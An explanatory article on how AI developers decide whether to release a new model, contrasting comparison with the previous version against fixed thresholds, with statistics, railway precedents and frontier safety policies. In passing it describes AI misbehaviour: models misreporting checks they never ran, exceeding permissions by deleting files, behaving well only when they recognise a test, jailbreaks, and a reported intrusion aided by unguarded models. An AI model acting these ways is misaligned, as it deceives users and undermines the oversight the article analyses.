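# Comparing a new AI model with its predecessor or with a fixed threshold: how release decisions are made

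## What a release gate is and the two ways to set one

AI developers often replace their models with new versions. A *release gate* is the rule a developer uses to decide, from test results, whether a new version should replace the one its customers are using. The new version is the *candidate*, and the version in service is the *incumbent*. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of OpenAI's range. Before the release, GPT-6 Astra was the candidate and GPT-5.6 Sol was the incumbent.

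Developers can set a release gate in two ways. They can compare the candidate with the current model and release it if it is no worse, or they can choose a threshold beforehand and release the candidate if it reaches that threshold, whatever earlier versions scored. The two rules often lead to the same decision but can lead to opposite ones, and a developer that issues a new version every few weeks applies its rule repeatedly.

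### How a candidate reaches release

Training usually leaves a developer with several saved versions of a model to choose from. The developer scores the promising ones on test suites, which are fixed sets of tasks with criteria for what counts as a failure. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company finds a way in which a model misbehaves, it often builds a suite around that failure and tracks the scores from one model generation to the next. Some of its suites check whether a model working on a computer gets around an explicit denial of access, and others check whether it hides from the user an obstacle that kept it from finishing. A score that worsens between generations is called a regression.

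At the largest companies, a release gate combines rules with judgement, and people make the final decision. OpenAI takes a model through sandboxed research, then use by its own employees, then public release, and requires a safety review before each step forward (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test reports for the most severe risks and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Besides test scores, OpenAI considers what it observes during training and internal use, controlled experiments, and attempts by other AI agents to provoke bad behaviour.

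Smaller projects can leave the decision to software, which makes the rule easier to see. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a pipeline for improving AI agents that produces one candidate per round. If the candidate passes the gate, it becomes the next official version. Otherwise, the pipeline discards it. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a small language model that trains on tasks it proposes itself. A candidate must pass four checks, all on material it did not train on, and a check that nobody ran counts as a failure. One check requires the candidate to beat the current version by more than chance would explain. Another limits forgetting by requiring that accuracy on the test suite of every earlier release drop by no more than five percentage points. If a release turns out badly, the operator can roll back to the version it was built from.

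### The two rules as formulas

Let *p* be a model's failure rate, the share of test tasks on which it does the unwanted thing. A *non-regression gate* passes a candidate whose failure rate is no higher than the incumbent's, give or take a small allowance:

$$\text{release if } \; p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + m$$

The allowance *m*, called the *margin*, is the largest drop in score that still passes as "no worse". Some margin is hard to avoid because test scores vary by chance. With *m* at zero, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would fail close to half the time. Published margins are a few percentage points. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses 0.05, and *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for systems that look up documents before they answer, uses 0.03.

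A *fixed threshold* leaves the incumbent out of the formula:

$$\text{release if } \; p_{\text{new}} \le T$$

Here *T* is a required level of behaviour or risk that does not depend on how earlier versions scored.

The two rules can lead to different release decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the unwanted behaviour is misreporting, such as a model telling its user that it ran a check it never ran. The margin is 1 percentage point and the threshold is 5%.

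| | Incumbent's failure rate | Candidate's failure rate | Non-regression gate | Fixed threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor incumbent | 12% | 8% | Release (limit 13%) | Hold back |
| Good incumbent | 1% | 3% | Hold back (limit 2%) | Release |

With the poor incumbent, the candidate cuts misreporting by a third but still misses the threshold. A developer that follows the fixed threshold keeps the worse model in service until a better candidate is ready, unless it also withdraws the incumbent. With the good incumbent, the candidate passes the threshold even though it misreports three times as often, so at a million tasks a day, releasing it would raise the number of false reports from 10,000 to 30,000 a day.

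A non-regression limit can also change after each release, tightening if the new model does better than its predecessor and loosening if it does worse. If the developer releases the 8% model, the non-regression limit for the next candidate falls from 13% to 9%, while the fixed threshold stays at 5%.

### What counts as "no worse"

The formulas treat failure rates as known, but a developer has only estimates from a limited number of tests. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how much depends on who carries the burden of proof. Write *d* for the measured rise in the failure rate, *σ* for its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation), and *z* for 1.645, the usual multiplier for a one-sided 5% error rate. A *no-detected-harm rule* releases the candidate unless the data show that it exceeds the margin:

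$$d - z\sigma \le m$$

A *non-inferiority test* releases it only if the data show that it stays within the margin:

$$d + z\sigma \le m$$

The no-detected-harm rule and the non-inferiority test differ by one sign, so poor data affects them in opposite ways. Running fewer tests increases *σ*, which makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which the candidate is truly worse by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Although the loss is four times the margin, this candidate would be released about 56% of the time under the no-detected-harm rule, compared with less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority test.

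A candidate can improve on average and still get worse for one language or one group of customers. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the tests into slices fixed in advance and require the candidate to stay within the margin on every one. They simulated a candidate that was slightly past the margin on one of 32 slices, with 512 test examples per slice. It passed a no-detected-harm rule in 99.7% of trials and a non-inferiority test in 2.6%. But when they applied their procedure to real image classifiers for handwritten digits, it returned the incumbent in every run, even one where average accuracy had gone up, because there were too few test examples to establish non-inferiority.

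The gate in *AgentDevel* compares a candidate with the incumbent task by task, counting how many tasks flip from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. A candidate that fixes 30 tasks and breaks 20 has a better total than the incumbent but fails 20 tasks that the incumbent passed.

A developer using a fixed threshold needs the same statistical care, although it has only one model to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 independent tests with no failures. For a threshold of 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 such tests, again with no failures.

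Some gates can send a candidate for review instead of promoting or blocking it. The software in *AGO AI Quality Gate* estimates the probability that the candidate is worse than the baseline by at least the margin, and blocks the release if that probability is above 0.80. The stricter of its two settings sends the candidate for review if the probability is from 0.40 to 0.80, which delays some good candidates. In simulations, this setting promoted truly better versions 71.5% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the conditions, compared with 76.7% to 99.8% for a naive rule.

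### Thresholds on conduct and thresholds on capability

A threshold can apply to a model's conduct, such as how often it misreports its work, or to its capabilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model can have that capability even if it refuses every such request.

AI companies have published many capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* names two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI also sets in advance the automated test scores that indicate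 a model may have reached a level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document. The first Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was similar. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy matched capability levels with required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also includes commitments to halt development when dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections.

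These thresholds differ from the *T* in the formula because a developer may still release a model that crosses one if it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and that the company released it with stronger protections. A non-regression gate would make little sense here, because developers train each model to be more capable than the last, and a rule against any rise in dangerous capability would stop most new models.

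Numerical thresholds for conduct are much rarer. The *Preparedness Framework* lists "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception as one possible ground for trusting a model, but does not give a rate that would count as sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. These tiers mainly describe what the model could do, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. When the company does report on conduct, it tends to compare models. The headline result on misreporting during coding tasks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The card also mentions a "safety bar" for the model's behaviour but does not give a number for it.

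So the published policies already use fixed thresholds for capability. The choice between the two rules is still open for conduct, where outsiders mostly see comparisons with the previous version.

### Why the choice matters more in 2026

Developers now release new versions within weeks of each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its Astra line, on 3 September 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after that decision (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Because GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, GPT-6 Astra was still the incumbent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with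 it.

OpenAI updated the cheaper Sol line faster. It introduced GPT-6 Sol in the week before 28 September, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and upgraded it to GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference on 29 September, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. GPT-6.2 Sol came out together with GPT-6.2 Astra, making three Sol versions in about two months, the first two roughly a week apart. A week is little time to learn how the current model behaves in use before comparing the next one with it, and OpenAI warns that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

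When releases are frequent, how a rule performs over many uses matters as much as its result for one model. If each model may be slightly worse than the last, the losses could add up to a large decline even though every release passed, a problem called *creep*. Repeated testing on the same data also makes the tests less reliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data and releasing any that passed. At least one harmful candidate passed in 97.5% of trials, and correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

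Some people argue that a release gate should compare a candidate with the previous version, others that it should require a fixed threshold, and others that it should do both, so that the candidate must meet whichever limit is stricter. They disagree largely over three questions. The first is whether small permitted losses add up over many releases. The second is whether anyone can set a number for *value-laden behaviour*, such as refusing requests, flattering users or acting without asking, where the right amount is a matter of judgement. The third is whether a threshold stays fixed once the models, the tests and the company's policies have changed.

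## The case for comparing with the previous version

Failure rates on hard tests are easier to interpret when a new model is compared with its predecessor than as absolute numbers, and chance affects the comparison less when both models answer the same prompts. The predecessor also has a record with real customers, who keep using it for as long as the developer holds back a better replacement. French regulators have applied a similar comparison rule to metros and trams for about twenty years, but their conditions for using it are stricter than any a fast-moving AI developer could meet.

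### Hard tests rank models better than they measure them

OpenAI tests how its models handle unsafe requests with a set of conversations called the Production Benchmarks. It created the set after its models began to score near the maximum on an earlier one. It modelled the conversations on difficult examples from real use and chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Because of that choice, OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the error rates do not represent average use, and it includes earlier models' scores as a guide to relative performance. It gives a similar warning about its tests of how models treat users under 18.

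A failure rate on a test set depends on how many hard prompts the developer included. Suppose a candidate fails 200 of 1,000 hard prompts, a rate of 20%. If the developer adds 3,000 easy prompts that no model fails, the rate drops to 5% although the candidate has not changed. The previous model, which fails 300 of the hard prompts, drops from 30% to 7.5%, so the candidate does better on both sets. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a test score usually has no meaning on its own and is useful mainly in comparison with other models' scores.

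Changing the mix of prompts leaves the ranking the same but changes the gap between the models. Suppose a different candidate fails 360 of the hard prompts, against the incumbent's 300. On the hard set it is six percentage points worse, so a gate with a three-point margin blocks its release. On the diluted set it fails 9% against 7.5%, so it passes the same gate. To choose a margin in percentage points, a developer has to know roughly how much a one-point difference on that test matters to customers, which it also has to know to choose a fixed threshold. A margin written as a ratio would avoid the problem here, since the candidate fails 20% more prompts than the incumbent on both sets.

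A test built from earlier models' failures also favours new models. Suppose two models each fail 1% of ordinary prompts, mostly different ones. On a set of prompts the incumbent failed, the incumbent does badly, while the candidate does well because it mostly fails on other prompts. Even a candidate that fails 2% of ordinary prompts could score higher than the incumbent on this set. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. AI attackers wrote the test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected. A developer can reduce the bias by adding a random sample of ordinary prompts, or cases that testers found by attacking the candidate.

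### Asking both models the same questions

Chance affects a test score in two ways. The prompts may happen to be harder than usual, and a model may answer the same prompt well one time and badly another. If the new model and its predecessor answer the same prompts, an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of that effect.

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. Let *s* be a model's result on one prompt, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let *n* be the number of prompts. The variance of the measured difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

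$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_{\text{new}}) + \text{Var}(s_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_{\text{new}}, s_{\text{old}})}{n}$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. It is zero when each model gets its own random set of prompts. Miller expects it to be positive even for unrelated models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. He recommends pairing wherever practical for this reason.

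Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. Each fails 100, and 80 of those failures are on the same prompts. The per-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for each model, and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.07. The variance of the difference in failure rates is then (0.09 + 0.09 − 0.14) / 1,000 = 0.00004. If each model had a separate set of 1,000 prompts, it would be 0.00018. The table shows the results of a non-inferiority test with a margin of two percentage points for both designs.

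| | Standard error of the difference | Upper limit on the candidate's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 1.34 points | 2.2 points | Hold back |
| Same prompts | 0.63 points | 1.0 point | Release |

To reach the same precision with separate prompts, the developer would need 4,500 for each model.

The gain is smaller for real models unless the developer also repeats the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models that solve about half of them. If two models answer different questions, their scores have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The required difference falls to 8 points if they answer the same questions, and to 2 to 4 points if several answers to each question are also averaged. Using the same questions removes much of the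 noise from the choice of questions, but it leaves the noise from variation in a model's answers, which Wang found was usually larger.

With a fixed threshold, the developer measures only one model, so a second model's noise never enters the result. The usual case for pairing leaves out this advantage. If the two models' scores are equally variable, the paired difference is more precise than a single score only when the correlation between them exceeds 0.5. In the worked example the correlation is 0.78, and the standard error is 0.63 points for the difference, against 0.95 for the candidate's own failure rate. Wang's rule of thumb for many tests, however, is that the paired difference is about as noisy as one model's score, so pairing alone leaves the two kinds of gate roughly equal in precision. The comparison is more precise when the developer averages repeated answers or when the two versions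 are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same saved model, on 500 software tasks, and found that the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much noise as the variation in answers.

Comparison also protects against some errors in grading. Developers often use another AI model to grade the answers, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that this grader need not be perfect, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. A grader that adds three points to every model's failure rate would make a test against a 5% threshold unreliable but would not alter the difference between two models. A grader that misses a fixed share of failures, however, shrinks that difference. If it misses 40%, a rise from 10% to 15% looks like a rise from 6% to 9%, so a test that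 tolerates a three-point rise can pass a model whose failure rate rose by five points. If the change affects only failures the grader cannot detect, as Kaplan concedes, the comparison will not reveal it at all.

In Kaplan's experiments, a comparison missed a large change. He trained two small open models further on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and compared them with versions trained only on correct advice. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, as it does by default, its answers were indistinguishable from those of the correctly trained version even with three-quarters of the advice harmful, and they clearly worsened only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same versions of Qwen gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A developer that compared versions only in their default setting could release a candidate that behaves much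 worse for customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

Giving both models the same prompts cannot correct for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, if the new model has more of it than its predecessor. A new model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look better than it is, however many prompts are used. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results but could not rule it out.

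### Inheriting the incumbent's record

Customers use a model in far more situations than any test set covers. OpenAI continues to monitor its safety categories after a launch and adjusts its safeguards in response, so by the time a new model is ready, the company has evidence about the previous version that it could not have collected before releasing it. If that evidence is reassuring and the new model does no worse than the previous version on a broad set of tests, the developer has some reason to expect that the new model will do no worse in use.

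The strength of that reason depends on how closely the tests resemble real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI brought testing closer to real work with a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Safeguards also matter, because customers use a model together with filters and monitoring, whereas OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks on the model alone. The previous model's good record may be due in large part to its filters, so that record counts in a candidate's favor only if the candidate has protection at least as good.

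A predecessor's record is a poor guide to the risks of a new model's new abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so its predecessor's record contained no evidence of how often a model with such skill would misuse it. Even if two models fail equally often, the newer one could do more harm, because expected harm also depends on how much damage each failure does. If both exceed their permissions once in 10,000 tasks, but the newer one does ten times as much damage each time, its expected harm is ten times as high. OpenAI supplemented the comparison with other measures, including new monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools.

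Comparing a model with its predecessor can miss risks that come from new uses of the same model. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A release check that compares versions doesn't cover such a case, because there is no new version to check. Yet experience with conversations and coding tasks covers only part of what can go wrong when an agent runs all day on someone's behalf.

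The inference also fails if the incumbent was never acceptable. An incumbent always passes a comparison with itself because the difference is zero, so the procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose can return the incumbent without retesting it when a candidate fails. They state that the guarantee covers only the chosen scores, slices and test conditions. It limits how much worse than the incumbent a release can be, so a developer needs separate evidence that the incumbent was acceptable.

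### The railway precedent

In transport, safety engineers call the non-regression rule GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new rail or tram system in France must carry an overall risk no higher than that of any equivalent existing system, as Haugen and Rausand explain in *Risk acceptance criteria*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. French law now words the rule as "overall at least equivalent" (GAME). A 2017 decree applies it to every new metro, tram or similar system, and to every modified part of an old one, to protect passengers, staff and third parties.

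Railways elsewhere in Europe use the comparison as one method among several. In 2009 the European Union adopted a Common Safety Method for significant changes to a railway. According to *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016), a company can follow established codes of practice or compare the new system with a reference system under GAMAB. If neither is possible, it has to estimate the risk explicitly. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) points out that the whole method assumes the current situation is safe. Van Veen thought this was true of western European railways, where serious accidents are very rare. His example of a suitable comparison is the station platform, which railways have built in much the same way for more than 170 years.

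The word "overall" lets a designer offset a loss in one place with a gain in another. Haugen and Rausand note that GAMAB does not address particular risks, so a new system may distribute them differently from the old. Suppose an existing tram line causes ten serious injuries a year, six from falls on board and four from collisions with pedestrians. A new line that causes two from falls and seven from collisions would pass because its total is nine, although pedestrians are worse off.

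STRMTG, the French government's technical service for guided transport, sets limits on such trades in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). A designer may make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a stronger feature elsewhere, or with an operating measure such as a special maintenance requirement. But a designer may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a train striking a pedestrian. STRMTG treats the two groups separately because of the severity of collective accidents and the public's particular aversion to them.

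The same question arises for any release gate that adds up different kinds of failure. A candidate could pass because it misreports its work less often, even though it deletes more files without permission. A developer that followed the French practice would let gains offset losses among failures of similar severity, but would not let fewer minor errors offset a greater risk of disaster.

STRMTG also restricts what can serve as the reference. The existing system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. It must do a comparable job in comparable conditions, and the designer must identify every difference between the old system and the new. The designer must also account for improvements in good practice since the reference system was built, so the required level of safety can rise even if the reference stays the same. Binding regulations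 take priority over the comparison. If the reference system turns out to be unsafe, proving that a new system is equivalent is not sufficient for permission to operate it.

Few AI models could serve as a reference under these conditions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, as Bloomberg reported, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when the first model had been in service for less than three months. Experience with a popular model does accumulate faster than experience with a tram line, since the model may handle more tasks in a day than the line carries passengers in a year. But some problems appear only after time as well as heavy use, for example when attackers gradually learn a model's weaknesses or users come to depend on its advice.

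France has extended the rule to driverless road transport, where new uses are a practical problem. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) requires a fresh safety analysis for every route, even if the same vehicles already run safely elsewhere, because traffic, speeds and the mix of road users differ from place to place. If no comparable system exists, the designer must do a specific safety study instead. An AI developer could likewise require a fresh safety analysis when a model moves from chat to always-on agents.

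### The cost of holding a better model back

Delaying a better model also harms customers. In the earlier example, the poor incumbent misreports its work in 12% of tasks and the candidate does so in 8%. At a million tasks a day, keeping the incumbent means 40,000 more false reports daily. If the developer needs six weeks to produce a candidate that meets the 5% threshold, customers receive nearly 1.7 million false reports that an immediate release would have prevented. For a developer that will keep the incumbent running in any case, this is a strong reason to release the better model now and continue working towards the threshold.

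A developer can avoid some of the harm the current model does without releasing the new one. It can withdraw the current model from the tasks where it does the most harm, or have people check its reports, though customers then lose some of the service.

A lower failure rate may not reduce the total harm, either. If the better model's popularity doubles the number of tasks to two million a day, its 8% failure rate will produce 160,000 false reports a day, up from 120,000. The developer might reply that many of the new tasks would otherwise have gone to a rival's worse model. The French regulator STRMTG rejected a similar argument about trams. A new tram line may draw people away from more dangerous road travel, but STRMTG does not let the line's designers count that benefit, because doing so would lower the safety of future systems.

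Non-regression gates can also delay releases, because a strict non-inferiority test holds back good candidates when there is too little data. A developer can shorten the delay by collecting more test results, which is safer than loosening the rule to require only that no harm was detected.

The harm from delay is a reason to release a candidate that is better than the incumbent, but it isn't a reason to allow a margin. If the incumbent misreports in 1% of tasks and the margin is one percentage point, a candidate that misreports in 2% can pass a non-regression gate, and releasing it would add 10,000 false reports a day. A developer that releases it anyway must be counting on some other benefit, such as lower cost or greater ability, and the margin is the amount of extra misreporting it will accept for that benefit.

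## The case for fixed thresholds

One argument for a fixed threshold is that a new model can be no worse than the current one and still not be safe enough to release. The current model may itself be unacceptable, and the same failure rate can do more harm as customers give models more work and more power. A limit written in advance is also harder to argue away when a launch is due.

### The incumbent may not be good enough

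The first model in a line has no predecessor, so its developer must have judged, openly or not, that it was good enough to release. Every later comparison depends on that judgement. If the first model misreports its work in 12% of tasks and each of ten successors exactly matches the one before, the tenth still misreports its work in 12% of tasks, even though all ten passed a non-regression gate.

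A developer may also choose a poor model for the comparison. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, although versions of Sol without guardrails had helped break into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model. For example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that an attacker acquires a biological weapon. They found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on how much risk they would accept. To set a fixed threshold, a company has to decide on such a limit. If it uses only a non-regression gate, it can release models without making that decision, because it accepts whatever risk the incumbent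 poses, plus the margin.

### The same failure rate with ten times the use

If *N* is the number of tasks a day, *p* the failure rate and *s* the average damage per failure, a model's expected daily harm is

$$H = N \times p \times s$$

A release gate that compares only failure rates leaves out *N* and *s*. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in one of every 100,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day. Its successor has the same failure rate, but customers give it ten million tasks a day because it is much more useful. The number of tasks in which files are deleted without permission then rises from about 10 a day to about 100.

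| | Tasks a day | Failure rate | Deletions a day | Failure rate that would keep harm at the old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Candidate with ten times the use | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| The same candidate, if each deletion also does three times the damage | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 3 million |

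A non-regression gate would pass the candidate in both cases, even though it does ten times as much harm in one and thirty times as much in the other.

A fixed limit on the failure rate has the same weakness. If the threshold stays at 5% while use grows tenfold, the number of permitted failures also grows tenfold. To avoid this, a developer has to fix the total harm it will tolerate, *L*, and recalculate the permitted failure rate, *T* = *L* / (*N* × *s*), whenever customers use the model more or give it more power. The developer also has to forecast use before the release, or cap use until it has real figures.

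The main reply is that the benefits grow with use too. Aviation regulators accept this reasoning to a degree. In the United States, as Koessler and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have one such failure a century, and a fleet flying 100 million hours would have one a decade. Allowing more failures as use grows is easiest to defend when the people at risk also benefit, as airline passengers do. It is harder to defend when an AI agent breaks into the computers of a company that never used it, or when a single failure could be a catastrophe.

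A constant test score may also hide a decline if real tasks become harder. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and models to face harder challenges over time. He therefore takes similar scores from one model to the next as a sign that models are falling behind.

### A limit written before the results arrive

By the time a new model's test results arrive, the company may have spent heavily on it, planned a launch and seen a rival release something better. Under that pressure, people can find reasons to accept almost any result. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds help prevent such motivated reasoning about acceptable risk and make a company more likely to act on its risk estimates.

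A developer can set a margin in advance too, so a non-regression gate offers some of the same protection. The two rules differ more when a developer gives in to pressure and releases a much worse model as an exception. The non-regression limit then loosens for the next candidate, while a fixed threshold stays the same.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra suggests that written thresholds can affect decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, before the release, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on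 hold. However, the Hugging Face break-in had given the company another reason for caution, so it is hard to know how much the threshold contributed.

Commercial pressure can also change the threshold itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* more narrowly allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

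Because Anthropic had published its commitment, it had to abandon it in public. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on, though he credits it with admitting the change in advance. A company that had never published a threshold could have made the same decision without outsiders noticing.

### From tolerable harm to a test score

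Risk managers in other industries start with a type of harm, decide how often they could tolerate it, and work back to what the equipment or its operators must achieve. In the UK nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The limits can also depend on who is exposed. Oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

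A developer could derive a threshold for a coding agent in the same way. The figures here are invented:

1. The developer decides that it can tolerate one incident a year in which the agent permanently destroys a customer's data.
2. Customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, or 3.65 billion a year. One task in 1,000 gives it the opportunity to cause such a loss, which makes 3.65 million opportunities.
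3. Safeguards outside the model, such as restricted permissions and backups, prevent 99% of attempts from causing a permanent loss. The model can therefore make 100 attempts a year for every incident.
4. The permitted rate is 100 attempts in 3.65 million opportunities, or 1 in 36,500.
5. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, the developer needs about 110,000 independent tests without a single attempt.

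The last step works only if the tests resemble real tasks. A developer that deliberately tempts the model to delete data will probably see more attempts than customers would. To turn the limit for real use into a limit for the test, the developer has to estimate how many more, and that estimate may be little better than a guess.

Testing alone also cannot show that a system meets a very low limit. To demonstrate aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight-hours by testing, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts with an analysis of how those parts could fail together. AI developers can measure some safeguards in a similar way, but they have no comparable list of parts for the model itself.

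Koessler and colleagues were early to propose applying this approach to the most severe AI risks. A company might decide that the probability of criminals using its model to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. This limit on the likelihood and severity of harm is called a *risk threshold*. The company would then map the ways the model could lead to that damage and identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That capability becomes the capability threshold.

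Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding on a release, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. A company that has to keep its risk estimate below a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. The researchers consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on prevention.

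Companies have since adopted this proposal's capability thresholds more fully than its risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protection. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published policies by March 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk rather than setting a tolerable probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and also refers to "acceptable levels" of risk without giving a probability.

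Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object that the companies wrote these thresholds themselves and decide whether their own models have crossed them. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds for AI.

### What the companies' thresholds limit

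OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels of its *Preparedness Framework* in November 2026. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first released OpenAI model to reach High for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must generally have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

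These thresholds also involve comparisons, with the tools of 2021 or the pace of research in 2024. But the reference year stays the same when OpenAI releases a new model, whereas the incumbent in a non-regression gate changes. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

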